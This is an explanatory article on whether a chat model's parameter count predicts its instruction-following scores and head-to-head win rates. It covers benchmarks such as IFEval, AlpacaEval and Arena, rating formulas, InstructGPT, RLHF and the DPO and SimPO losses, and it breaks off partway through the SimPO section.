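# Whether parameter count predicts instruction-following and win rates among chat models

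## Parameter counts, chat models and how their answers are scored

A parameter is a numerical weight that a model learns during training. Large language models have from under a billion to more than a trillion parameters, and this count, usually given in billions (B), is the most common measure of a model's size. Developers often put it in the model's name, so a user choosing a chat model may see it before any test result. Many people treat the count as a guide to quality, expecting a 70B model to follow instructions more faithfully than an 8B model and to win more often when someone compares their answers side by side.

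Views differ on how well parameter count predicts a chat model's performance. One view is that larger models do better. Another is that most of the difference comes from the training that teaches a model which answers people prefer, so a well-trained small model can outperform a large one. A third is that the comparisons themselves may be unreliable, because human voters and automated judges may reward long, neatly formatted answers as much as capable ones. Testing any of these views requires careful definitions of size and success.

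### Total and active parameters

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers, each of which multiplies them by parameters and adds up the results. The final output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the parameters so that these probabilities fit real text more closely. A model with more parameters can store more patterns, but it needs more memory and usually more computation.

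In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into blocks, called "experts", and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Its size is therefore given as two numbers, the total parameters and the active parameters used for any one token. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists a current example, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, under a name that includes "550b-a55b", which by the usual naming convention means 550 billion total parameters and 55 billion active ones. Running the model requires memory for all 550 billion parameters, but each token takes roughly as much computation as it would in a 55B dense model.

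A size comparison can change depending on whether it uses total or active parameters. The same changelog lists two versions of Google's Gemma 4, gemma-4-31b and gemma-4-26b-a4b. Their total parameter counts are similar, but the first, a dense model, has almost eight times as many active parameters as the second. Outsiders have neither number for many closed models. OpenAI, for example, gave no count for GPT-4 when it released the model in 2023. Evidence about size therefore comes mostly from models whose weights anyone can download.

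### From base model to chat model

A chat model starts as a base model, which learns only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A base model may contain a lot of knowledge and still answer badly, because nothing in its training separates answering a question from continuing the text around it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared LLaMA-13B, a base model, with Vicuna-13B, which they had made by training LLaMA-13B further on conversations. Asked for three examples of how bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life, Vicuna wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment, while the base model gave "increasing the money supply" three times, with small variations.

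Post-training covers all the steps that turn a base model into a chat model, and it usually starts with instruction tuning. Developers collect example requests paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. In an early and simple case, Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), researchers started from 175 instruction-and-answer pairs written by people, used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 similar demonstrations, and fine-tuned the 7B version of LLaMA on those. The model learns the form of a helpful answer by imitation, but the examples don't teach it which of two passable answers is better.

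Preference-based alignment trains chat models on comparisons between answers. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same request, and a person or another model marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model learns from these judgments to predict which answers people will like, and the chat model is then trained to score well by that prediction. Later methods such as DPO and SimPO train the chat model directly on the pairs. Some developers now add a step in which a program checks the answer and the result serves as the reward. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) describes this as one route researchers have taken towards more precise instruction following.

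These stages don't normally change the parameter count, so the "7B" in a model's name doesn't indicate how much post-training the developer did or how well they did it. The closest thing to a controlled comparison of sizes is to compare models within a family, which is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with similar data and methods.

### Two meanings of success

Claims about size and quality conflate two outcomes, compliance and preference. Compliance means the answer does what the request explicitly demanded, and preference means a person or an automated judge (a language model) picks the answer over a rival. These outcomes can differ, since a dull or false answer can stay within a word limit and a voter can prefer a fine essay that exceeds it. Five tests recur in the evidence, one for compliance and four for preference.

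| Test | Prompts | What it reports | Baseline | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541, fixed | Share of instructions followed | None | A program |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions, fixed | A grade for one answer, or a choice between two | None fixed | A language model, originally GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805, fixed | Win rate | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500, fixed | Win rate | GPT-4-0314, an early GPT-4 version | A language model such as GPT-4 Turbo |
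| Arena | Whatever visitors type | Rating | None; models meet one another | Visitors to the site |

### Compliance that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval as an alternative to human grading, which is slow and hard to reproduce, and to judging models, which may be biased or wrong. IFEval tests only verifiable instructions, meaning those that a short program can check. The 25 types include word limits, required and forbidden keywords, all-lowercase answers, JSON output and a ban on commas. To write the prompts, the researchers attached one to three of these instructions to a base request, used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the phrasing, and then edited the results by hand.

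One sample prompt in IFEval asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests the name, location and year, and adds: "Use less than 487 words." The sample answer gives John Gamgee, London and 1876 in eleven words. A program counts the words and marks the instruction as followed because there are fewer than 487. It would also pass an answer that named the wrong man. IFEval doesn't score truth or writing quality, which is useful here because a model can't raise its score just by writing more polished answers.

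Literal checks sometimes reject good answers. If a prompt demands a particular closing phrase and the model puts that phrase in bold, a simple text match fails because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues report both a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program checks eight versions of each answer, the original and seven with some combination of the bold and italic marks, the first line and the last line removed. It accepts the answer if any version passes, so it can also accept an answer that broke a word limit. Each score is reported as the share of individual instructions followed and as the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction. On the strict measure, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of instructions and satisfied 76.9% of prompts in full, while Google's PaLM 2 Small followed 55.8% and satisfied 43.1%. Zhou and colleagues call the two models "not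 directly comparable" because their parameter counts differ so much, so they already assumed that size affects the result.

Later tests use the same method with a wider range of constraints. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) gave five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 checkable rules at once. By 80 rules, no model produced any response that obeyed all of them.

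Compliance with instructions and general answer quality can also respond differently to the same change in training, so a result on one kind of test is weak evidence about the other. In experiments on choosing data for instruction tuning, *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* (2026) found that smaller, carefully selected datasets improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset gave better IFEval scores.

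### Preference, by people and by automated judges

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the main public source of human preferences between chat models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, for a tie or for "both are bad", and the site reveals the names only after the vote. No model serves as a fixed baseline. The site favors pairs of models with similar strength, because those take the most votes to tell apart.

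The site had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), more than 3 million by the spring of 2025. Arena reported over 5 million monthly users in January 2026, when it dropped the "LM" from its name.

Arena's visitors write the prompts, so the test changes as its visitors change, and the operators sometimes change it too. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats with a single model, converting those votes into comparisons between two models. These chats have longer and harder prompts, with more coding and instruction following. Arena ratings from 2024 and late 2026 are therefore based on different mixtures of prompts.

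Human votes are slow and expensive to gather, so developers often use an automated judge instead. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgments matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Automated judges also have biases, such as favouring longer answers and whichever answer comes first. The three automated tests in the table differ mainly in their questions and the opponent.

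MT-Bench has ten two-turn questions in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. In one question, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge can compare two models' answers or grade a single answer by itself.

AlpacaEval compares every model's answers with those of the same baseline model on the same instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the judge in the current version outputs the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and that the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The paper also introduced the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

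Arena-Hard-Auto takes its questions from Arena. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, began with 200,000 prompts from visitors and sorted them into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity and a need for domain knowledge, and the researchers drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics, or 500 in all. The judge rates its preference on a five-point scale and sees every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 1,000 judgments per model.

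Arena-Hard-Auto was designed to tell similar models apart. Among 20 leading models of early 2024, it separated 87.4% of the pairs with confidence, while MT-Bench separated only 22.6%. If two sizes of a model score about the same on MT-Bench, the test may just be too coarse to show the difference between them.

### Win rates and ratings

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, with ties usually counted as half. A rating compresses many comparisons, against many opponents, into one number per model. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which, as *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) notes, chess and Go federations also use to rank players. In the form that Son, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *Arena-Lite*, give for chat models, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on d, the rating of A minus the rating of B:

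P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With equal ratings, d is 0, the power of ten is 1 and each model's chance of winning is one half. For a gap of 46 points, 10^(−0.115) is about 0.767, so the higher-rated model wins with probability 1/1.767, or about 57%. A gap of 100 points gives 1/1.562, or about 64%. The higher-rated model wins ten times for every loss only when the gap reaches 400 points. A gap that looks wide on a leaderboard can therefore be modest in practice, since a model rated 46 points lower still wins about 43 comparisons in 100. Inverting the formula shows that a model that wins a share p of its comparisons with another is rated 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)) points above it.

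This is the Elo formula used in chess. An Elo system updates ratings after every game, and Arena at first reported Elo scores. Chiang and colleagues replaced them with a Bradley-Terry fit, which they judged better for statistical estimation. It uses all the votes together to find the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, since adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixed the scale by holding Mixtral-8x7B at 1114 in every period, so that scores from different dates could share one axis.

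A model's win rate depends on its opponent. If model A is rated 100 Elo points above model B, then against an opponent level with B, A wins 64% of the time and B wins 50%, a difference of 14 percentage points. Against an opponent rated 400 points above B, A wins 15% and B wins 9%. The difference in win rates shrinks to 6 percentage points even though the difference in ability is unchanged.

Win rates also changed when AlpacaEval replaced its baseline model. AlpacaEval's documentation lists win rates of 95.3% for GPT-4 and 26.5% for Alpaca 7B against the first baseline, text-davinci-003. Dubois and colleagues report 23.6% and 2.6% for the same two entries against GPT-4 Turbo, so GPT-4's lead fell from 69 percentage points to 21.

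The new version also changed the judge, so the new opponent does not account for all of that change. An older edition of AlpacaEval's documentation shows the judge's effect separately, because it keeps text-davinci-003 as the opponent throughout. GPT-4 scored 95.3% with itself as the judge, 77.0% with Anthropic's Claude and 73.8% with ChatGPT. Alpaca 7B's score rose from 26.5% with GPT-4 as the judge to 45.2% with ChatGPT. Changing only the judge can therefore cut the measured gap between a large model and a small one by more than half.

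Comparing every model with a fixed baseline also wastes information. Son and colleagues point out that when two models both beat the baseline on a prompt, or both lose to it, the result does not help rank them against each other. Such prompts are common when the baseline is very strong or very weak. Ratings fitted to head-to-head comparisons avoid this problem, but they assume that a single scale of strength describes every pairing.

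### What "predicts" can mean

Parameter count is predictive if knowing it helps to guess which of two models will follow instructions or win more often. How much it helps may depend on where the models come from.

Models within one family are built with similar data and methods, so a difference between the 8B and the 70B model is mostly an effect of size. When someone chooses among current models from different families, differences in data and post-training matter as well as size. Comparisons across years also reflect progress in methods, which can be fast. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) estimated from Arena's votes between May 2023 and August 2024 that an average model from the end of the period would score about 78% against an average model from the start. By the formula above, that is a gap of roughly 220 points in fifteen months.

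The same study suggests that relative judgments are safer than absolute ones for comparisons across years. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, so voters were growing harder to satisfy. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

Parameter count can predict win rates better within a model family than across families, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer's 2023 family has a 7B model rated 1000 and a 70B model rated 1100, and its 2024 family has the same two sizes rated 1150 and 1250. Within each family, the larger model wins 64% of the time. But the newer 7B model beats the older 70B model about 57% of the time. The larger model therefore wins more often in both same-family pairings, but in only three of the four possible pairings of a 7B model with a 70B model.

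The question is therefore how often, and by how much, the larger of two chat models does better on a named test. It needs separate answers for models from the same family, models from different families released at the same time, and models released years apart. Each comparison should state whether size means total or active parameters, and whether the test measures compliance or preference.

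## The case that larger models follow instructions better

People who expect larger models to follow instructions better argue from a general pattern in language models. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that "larger models tend to perform better at most tasks" and saw no reason for a helpful assistant to be an exception. The proposed explanation is that a larger model predicts text more accurately, holds more knowledge and generalises further from the same tuning examples. If so, the same post-training should improve a large base model more than a small one.

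### Why size could help

Compression directly measures how well a base model predicts text. A compressor can store each token in about −log2(p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/16 takes four, so better predictions make smaller files. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) applies this test to general text, scientific papers and code. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 base models score 8.62 at 0.8B parameters, 7.75 at 2B and 6.98 at 4B, where lower is better. Each doubling of size lowers the score by about 0.7.

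Factual recall also improves with size. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes Mistral's family of dense models with 3B, 8B and 14B parameters, all cut down from the same 24B parent. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the base models score 59.2, 68.1 and 74.9 in order of size, and the parent scores 79.3. Size matters less on MATH, a test of mathematical problems, where the three score between 60.1 and 67.6 and all beat the parent's 55.8. Training explains at least part of the difference between the two tests. The small models were trained to imitate a larger model's predictions, and using a larger model that had already gone through post-training improved mathematics a great deal but factual recall hardly at all. A chat model's size should therefore matter most when a request depends on facts that the user doesn't supply.

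The evidence is less clear on whether larger models learn more from the same tuning. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) describes the first FLAN experiments, in which Google researchers tuned models on many kinds of task and tested them on kinds they had left out. Tuning improved the largest models but made those with 8B parameters or fewer worse. One suggested reason was that the small models used up their capacity on the training tasks.

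A larger study a year later, *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung, Hou and colleagues, 2022), did not find that penalty. It tuned Google's PaLM at 8B, 62B and 540B on up to 1,836 tasks. All three sizes improved on new tests, and the 540B model remained far ahead. The 8B model's average score rose more, by 15.5 points compared with 9.4 for the 540B model, but the 8B model also had many more errors to correct. Tuning removed a slightly larger share of the 540B model's errors, 18.4% compared with 16.6%.

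Low starting scores also explain much of the largest model's extra gain in a more recent paper, *S0 Tuning* (2026). It applies one lightweight tuning method to four sizes of Qwen3.5 and reports gains that increase with size, from 2.6 percentage points at 0.8B to 19.0 at 2B, 23.6 at 4B and 44.0 at 9B. But the 9B model started at 32.1%, below the 4B model's 48.8%, because the test setup suppressed written reasoning and this hurt the larger model more. After tuning, the 9B model reached 76.1% and the 4B model about 72.4%.

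Mistral's experience with preference-based alignment is better evidence that small models are harder to train. Liu and colleagues applied an online form of DPO to the versions of Ministral 3 that reason at length before answering. In this method, the chat model writes two answers, a second model ranks them, and the chat model learns from the ranking. The 8B and 14B models improved substantially on public chat tests. The 3B model showed no significant improvement on those tests, though it did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations. Earlier, ordinary instruction tuning on reasoning examples had left the 3B model repeating itself, sometimes endlessly, so the developers had to train it to match a larger model's token probabilities instead.

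### Human preferences among prompted models

Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, ran an early test of the effect of size alone. They trained a series of models, each about four times the size of the last, on the same 400 billion tokens with the same architecture. For the human comparisons they used the five largest, from about 0.2B to 52B parameters. None of these models had gone through post-training. Each model had to continue in the manner of a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate.

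The judges were US contractors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A contractor asked for help with any text-based task, saw one answer from each of two models and chose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers randomised the order of the answers and displayed both at the slower model's speed, so that contractors could not use speed to tell which model was larger. They collected about 6,000 comparisons and fitted ratings to them. The table below gives the win rate for each pair of neighbouring sizes and the rating gap implied by the formula in the previous section.

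| Pair | Larger model's win rate | Implied rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2B and 0.8B | 66% | 115 |
| 0.8B and 3B | 60% | 70 |
| 3B and 13B | 66% | 115 |
| 13B and 52B | 55% | 35 |

Up to 13B, the ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of parameter count, by about 165 points for each tenfold increase. The total rise over the first three steps in size, a 66-fold increase, was 300 points. Between 13B and 52B the ratings barely changed, and smaller models did about equally well against both. The 3B model won 34% of its comparisons against each, and the 0.8B model won 26% against the 13B and 25% against the 52B.

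Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the contractors, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. This is plausible, since *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) later reported that Anthropic's researchers and the contractors agreed only about 63% of the time on a sample of similar judgments. But the comparisons can't rule out that most everyday requests don't need what a 52B model adds. Either way, the gain in ability did not produce a comparable gain in win rate.

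The same study offers some support for the claim about generalisation. The prompt contained no example of an assistant refusing a harmful request, yet larger models given the prompt did better at choosing the less harmful of two answers. On programming problems, the prompt made the smaller models worse and the 13B and 52B models better. Askell and colleagues suggested that it confused the small ones. The same examples again helped large models more, although a long prompt is not the same as tuning.

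### Preference training at several sizes

Bai and colleagues then applied RLHF to models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They started with models trained through context distillation to answer as if the long prompt were always present. Crowdworkers compared the models before and after RLHF. Ratings rose with size in both groups along "roughly parallel" lines, so RLHF added a similar number of rating points at each size.

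The training runs suggest why. As RLHF continues, the model's answers move away from those it would have given at the start, and researchers measure this movement as a KL divergence, D. For much of training, the reward (the preference model's score for the answers) rose in proportion to the square root of D, and at a similar rate for different sizes:

reward ≈ a + b√D

Here a is the reward at the start, which depends on the model's size, and b is roughly the same for all sizes. A larger model starts with a higher reward and, for the same amount of movement, stays higher by about the same margin. Bai and colleagues suggested that, if this holds, developers could train a small model with RLHF to estimate how a larger one would turn out. But the relation concerns predicted preferences, and the ratings crowdworkers gave during training did not match the predictions.

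The parallel lines show that larger models kept their advantage after preference-based alignment. The advantage did not grow, however, which weakens the claim that the same post-training always does more for a larger model. The lines also mean that a small model with RLHF can catch up with a much larger one without it, as OpenAI found with InstructGPT.

RLHF affected large and small models differently on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tests, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and TriviaQA. The small models lost accuracy after RLHF, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. The 13B and 52B models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and did about as well as before when it contained some. RLHF also lowered the programming scores of small models and raised those of large ones.

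Size may not be the only cause of the tax, for two reasons. Almost all the preference data came from conversations with 52B models, so the small models learned from judgments about answers unlike their own. The researchers also listed the options explicitly in multiple-choice questions, which they found helps large models and hurts small ones. Even so, crowdworkers rated the small models higher after RLHF although the models' test scores fell, so higher ratings don't prove that a model has become more capable.

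### Scores by size in recent families

Recent model families still show the trend when automated judges compare the answers. Liu and colleagues ran Ministral 3 and two competing families, Google's Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, through the same evaluation pipeline. Qwen3-VL is a version of Qwen3 that also accepts images. The scores below are for chat models without extended reasoning. WildBench is a judge-scored test made from difficult requests by real users.

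| Family | Size | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 3B | 30.5 | 56.8 |
| | 8B | 50.9 | 66.8 |
| | 14B | 55.1 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2B | 16.3 | 42.2 |
| | 4B | 43.8 | 56.8 |
| | 8B | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 31.8 | 49.1 |
| | 12B | 43.6 | 63.2 |

The larger model scores higher in every comparison within a family. Of these families, Ministral 3 comes closest to using the same training recipe at several sizes. Its developers removed layers and other parts from the 24B parent to make the 14B model, trained it to imitate the parent's predictions, and repeated the process to make the 8B and then the 3B. Each size then went through the same two stages of instruction tuning and online DPO.

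The gains shrink quickly as models grow, though. If we treat the Arena-Hard scores as win rates and convert them to ratings, going from 3B to 8B parameters adds about 149 points and going from 8B to 14B adds about 29. The second step is a smaller increase in size, but the gain per tenfold increase in parameters still falls from about 350 points to about 120. In Qwen3-VL, doubling from 2B to 4B adds about 241 points, and doubling again to 8B adds 63.

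Qwen3 covers a much wider range of sizes. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the following Arena-Hard scores for the models in "thinking" mode, where they reason at length before answering. The last two columns show the scores converted to ratings in the same way.

| Size | Arena-Hard | Gain over the previous size | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.5 | | |
| 1.7B | 43.1 | 365 | about 810 |
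| 4B | 76.6 | 254 | about 680 |
| 8B | 85.8 | 106 | about 350 |
| 32B | 93.8 | 159 | about 260 |
| 235B (22B active) | 95.6 | 63 | about 70 |

Converting win rates to ratings should correct for their flattening near 100%, but the gain per tenfold increase in parameters still falls at every step. The exact figures at the top deserve little weight because a small change in the score there changes the rating a lot. With thinking switched off, the gain at the last step is 113 points instead of 63. The largest model is also a mixture-of-experts model with fewer active parameters than the dense 32B, so the last step is a decrease in size when measured by active parameters.

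The Qwen3 comparison is also less controlled than the Ministral 3 one. The 32B and 235B models went through four stages of post-training, while the models up to 14B were trained mainly to imitate those two. Qwen's developers found that imitation gave small models better results than the four stages did, with a tenth of the computation. The table may therefore understate the effect of size under identical training.

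Scores in the two tables are not on the same scale. Mistral's pipeline scores Qwen3 14B at 42.7 without thinking, about the same as Qwen's own report lists for the 1.7B model with thinking.

Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) tested the newer Qwen3.5 family in *JudgeArena*, using Google's Gemma 4 31B as the judge. On most of their tests, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, performance improved with each increase in model size from 0.8B to 27B, by more than the statistical uncertainty. The exceptions were MT-Bench and a multilingual version of Arena-Hard. They presented the result as a check that the tests can distinguish between models. They assumed that larger Qwen3.5 models are better, so a failure to show this would have counted against the test.

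These scores measure preference, and a model that scores higher on them does not necessarily follow instructions better. In thinking mode, Qwen3 32B followed every instruction in 85.0% of IFEval's prompts under strict scoring, compared with 83.4% for the 235B model, although the larger model had the higher Arena-Hard score.

### Comparing models from different families

A trend within a family is only weak evidence for choosing between families, because their training recipes differ as well as their sizes. In Mistral's evaluation, Qwen3-VL 4B scored 43.8 on Arena-Hard and Gemma 3 12B scored 43.6, so a better recipe made up for a threefold difference in size. A smaller model can also beat a larger one from the same developer, as Qwen3-VL 8B did in the same evaluation when it scored 52.8, ten points more than the older, text-only Qwen3 14B.

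The differences can be much larger among models of similar size. Lushtaku and colleagues report AlpacaEval win rates of 78% for Qwen3.5-9B, 44% for Olmo-3-7B and 9% for both Apertus-8B and EuroLLM-9B. SmolLM3 has only 3B parameters but won 28%, about three times the rate of Apertus and EuroLLM. Part of its advantage may come from reasoning before it answers, which the other two do not do. Size has the expected effect within the EuroLLM family, where the 1.7B version won just 1%.

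Smaller models can also outperform larger ones before post-training. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Qwen3.5-2B compresses text slightly better than Minitron-4B, scoring 7.75 against 7.84 (lower is better). The *Qwen3 Technical Report* reports that the Qwen3 32B base model beat its predecessor, Qwen2.5 72B, on 10 of 15 tests with less than half the parameters.

Defenders of the claim can reply that it concerns only models that are otherwise alike, so these results do not contradict it. Whatever made Qwen3-VL 4B as good as Gemma 3 12B also made Qwen3-VL 8B better still. This reply holds for a developer, who can train models of several sizes the same way. Someone choosing between finished models can also use parameter count to compare models within a family, where it is most informative below about 8B. To compare models from different families, they would need to know how much each developer's training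 adds, which parameter count does not measure.

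## The case that training on preferences matters more than size

People who think preference training matters more than size point out that a bigger base model is better at continuing text but doesn't necessarily answer the user. They argue that a developer gains more by training a modest-sized model on people's preferences between answers than by adding parameters.

The results behind this view support a weaker claim, that a small aligned model can beat a much larger model with no alignment training, and a stronger one, that it can match a larger model that has had instruction tuning or preference-based alignment. Almost every chat model available today has had such training, so someone choosing between chat models needs evidence for the stronger claim. A win over an unaligned model mainly shows that post-training is necessary.

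### Beating a larger model that had no alignment

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known example of a model that beat an unaligned one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 models with 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters, each in three steps. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who supplied the human judgments.

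In the first step, which was ordinary instruction tuning, these labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers tuned GPT-3 on those answers.

In the second step, the labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. A separate 6B reward model learned to give the better answer in each pair a higher score by minimising

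loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l is the score of the rejected one. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, on a different scale from chess ratings. The reward model predicted its own labellers' choices 72% of the time, which is about how often two labellers agreed with each other.

In the third step, the chat model answered about 31,000 more prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to the instruction-tuned version, and the researchers mixed in ordinary text prediction so it would not lose other skills.

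Labellers compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3, which has about 135 times as many parameters, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The 175B InstructGPT beat GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time without those examples and 71% of the time with them, which correspond to leads of about 300 and 155 rating points.

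Ouyang and colleagues checked two possible sources of bias. Most of the test prompts were ones customers had written for earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

Size still helped among the aligned models, whose win rates rose from 1.3B to 175B parameters. The 175B InstructGPT was about 300 points above GPT-3, and the 1.3B version was also above GPT-3. If one scale fits all three models, the two InstructGPT models were therefore less than about 300 points apart.

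The difference in computation favours alignment even more. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and the reinforcement learning for the 175B InstructGPT took 60. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for its customers' requests, OpenAI would get more from aligning existing models than from training larger ones.

Preference training accounts for only part of InstructGPT's lead, because the first training step used no comparisons. The finished 175B model beat a 175B model trained with that step alone 73% of the time, a lead of about 175 points. It also beat a 175B GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's collection of tasks 78% of the time. The FLAN-tuned model lost so often because its training did not match what OpenAI's customers asked for. Public collections like FLAN's consist largely of classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

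### Why a base model loses so easily

A base model can lose badly to an aligned model of the same size with nearly the same knowledge. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the 7B version of Meta's Llama 2 with a copy they had tuned on 1,030 examples. The base model won 2.4% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval after correcting for length, which is equivalent to a gap of more than 600 Elo rating points.

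Crude changes closed much of the gap. When the researchers trained the base model on the answers alone, with the instructions deleted, it won 43% of the time against the properly tuned copy. They also left the base model untrained and combined its predictions with three handwritten rules, which gradually raised the chance of ending the answer, discouraged repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words. This version won 24% of the time. The ability to match an answer to an instruction seems to come mostly from pretraining, and a little tuning is enough to bring it out. A large base model is therefore easy to beat, although Hewitt and colleagues tested only 7B models and the size of the effect may have differed for GPT-3.

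*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) shows the same effect on a task without a judge. It compares 41 models with up to 9B parameters. Each model had to assign a user's request to one of a list of categories, such as "alarm_set" for a request to set an alarm. The 3B instruct version of Qwen2.5 had an average accuracy of 0.632 over eight datasets, against 0.600 for the 7B base version and 0.565 for the base version of Mistral-7B. In all six pairs that allowed a clean comparison, the instruct version beat its base model, by 0.012 to 0.095.

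The test gave a model credit for producing the category's exact name within 20 tokens, so a base model that didn't follow the format lost points regardless of what it had understood. Even so, the 3B model only tied with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and five of the six best models had between 7B and 9B parameters. Ganesh and colleagues grouped models only as base or instruct, so their result applies to post-training in general and can't isolate the effect of training on preferences.

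### How DPO trains a model on pairs of answers

The evidence about matching the performance of aligned models comes largely from small models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) or its variants. RLHF needs a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning stage, both hard to get right. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaced them with a single loss that developers can minimise directly on pairs of answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation in four steps.

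RLHF looks for the model π whose answers y to prompts x earn the highest average reward r(x, y), minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref. The reference is usually the instruction-tuned model at the start of training, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer, so the solution can't be used directly.

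The next step is to solve the same equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that someone prefers y_w to y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the two Z terms are equal and cancel. The last step puts the model in training in place of π* and asks it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible:

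DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The loss falls when the model raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference model, more than the rejected answer's.

This example uses an invented pair of answers, each 200 tokens long, with β = 0.1. The table gives the natural logarithm of each answer's probability before and after some training.

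| | Reference model | Model after some DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −300 | −290 |
| Rejected answer | −240 | −250 |

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After training, the logarithm has risen by 10 for the preferred answer and fallen by 10 for the rejected one. The scaled difference is 0.1 × (10 + 10) = 2, σ(2) is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. A rise of 10 over 200 tokens makes each token only about 5% more likely on average.

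### What SimPO changes

In this example, the loss is low even though the model is still far more likely to write the rejected answer (log probability −250) than the preferred one (−290). DPO rewards change relative to the reference model, but users see what the trained model is likely to write. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log probability in only about half of the training pairs.

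Their method drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log probability per token. It also demands that the preferred answer lead by a margin γ:

SimPO loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

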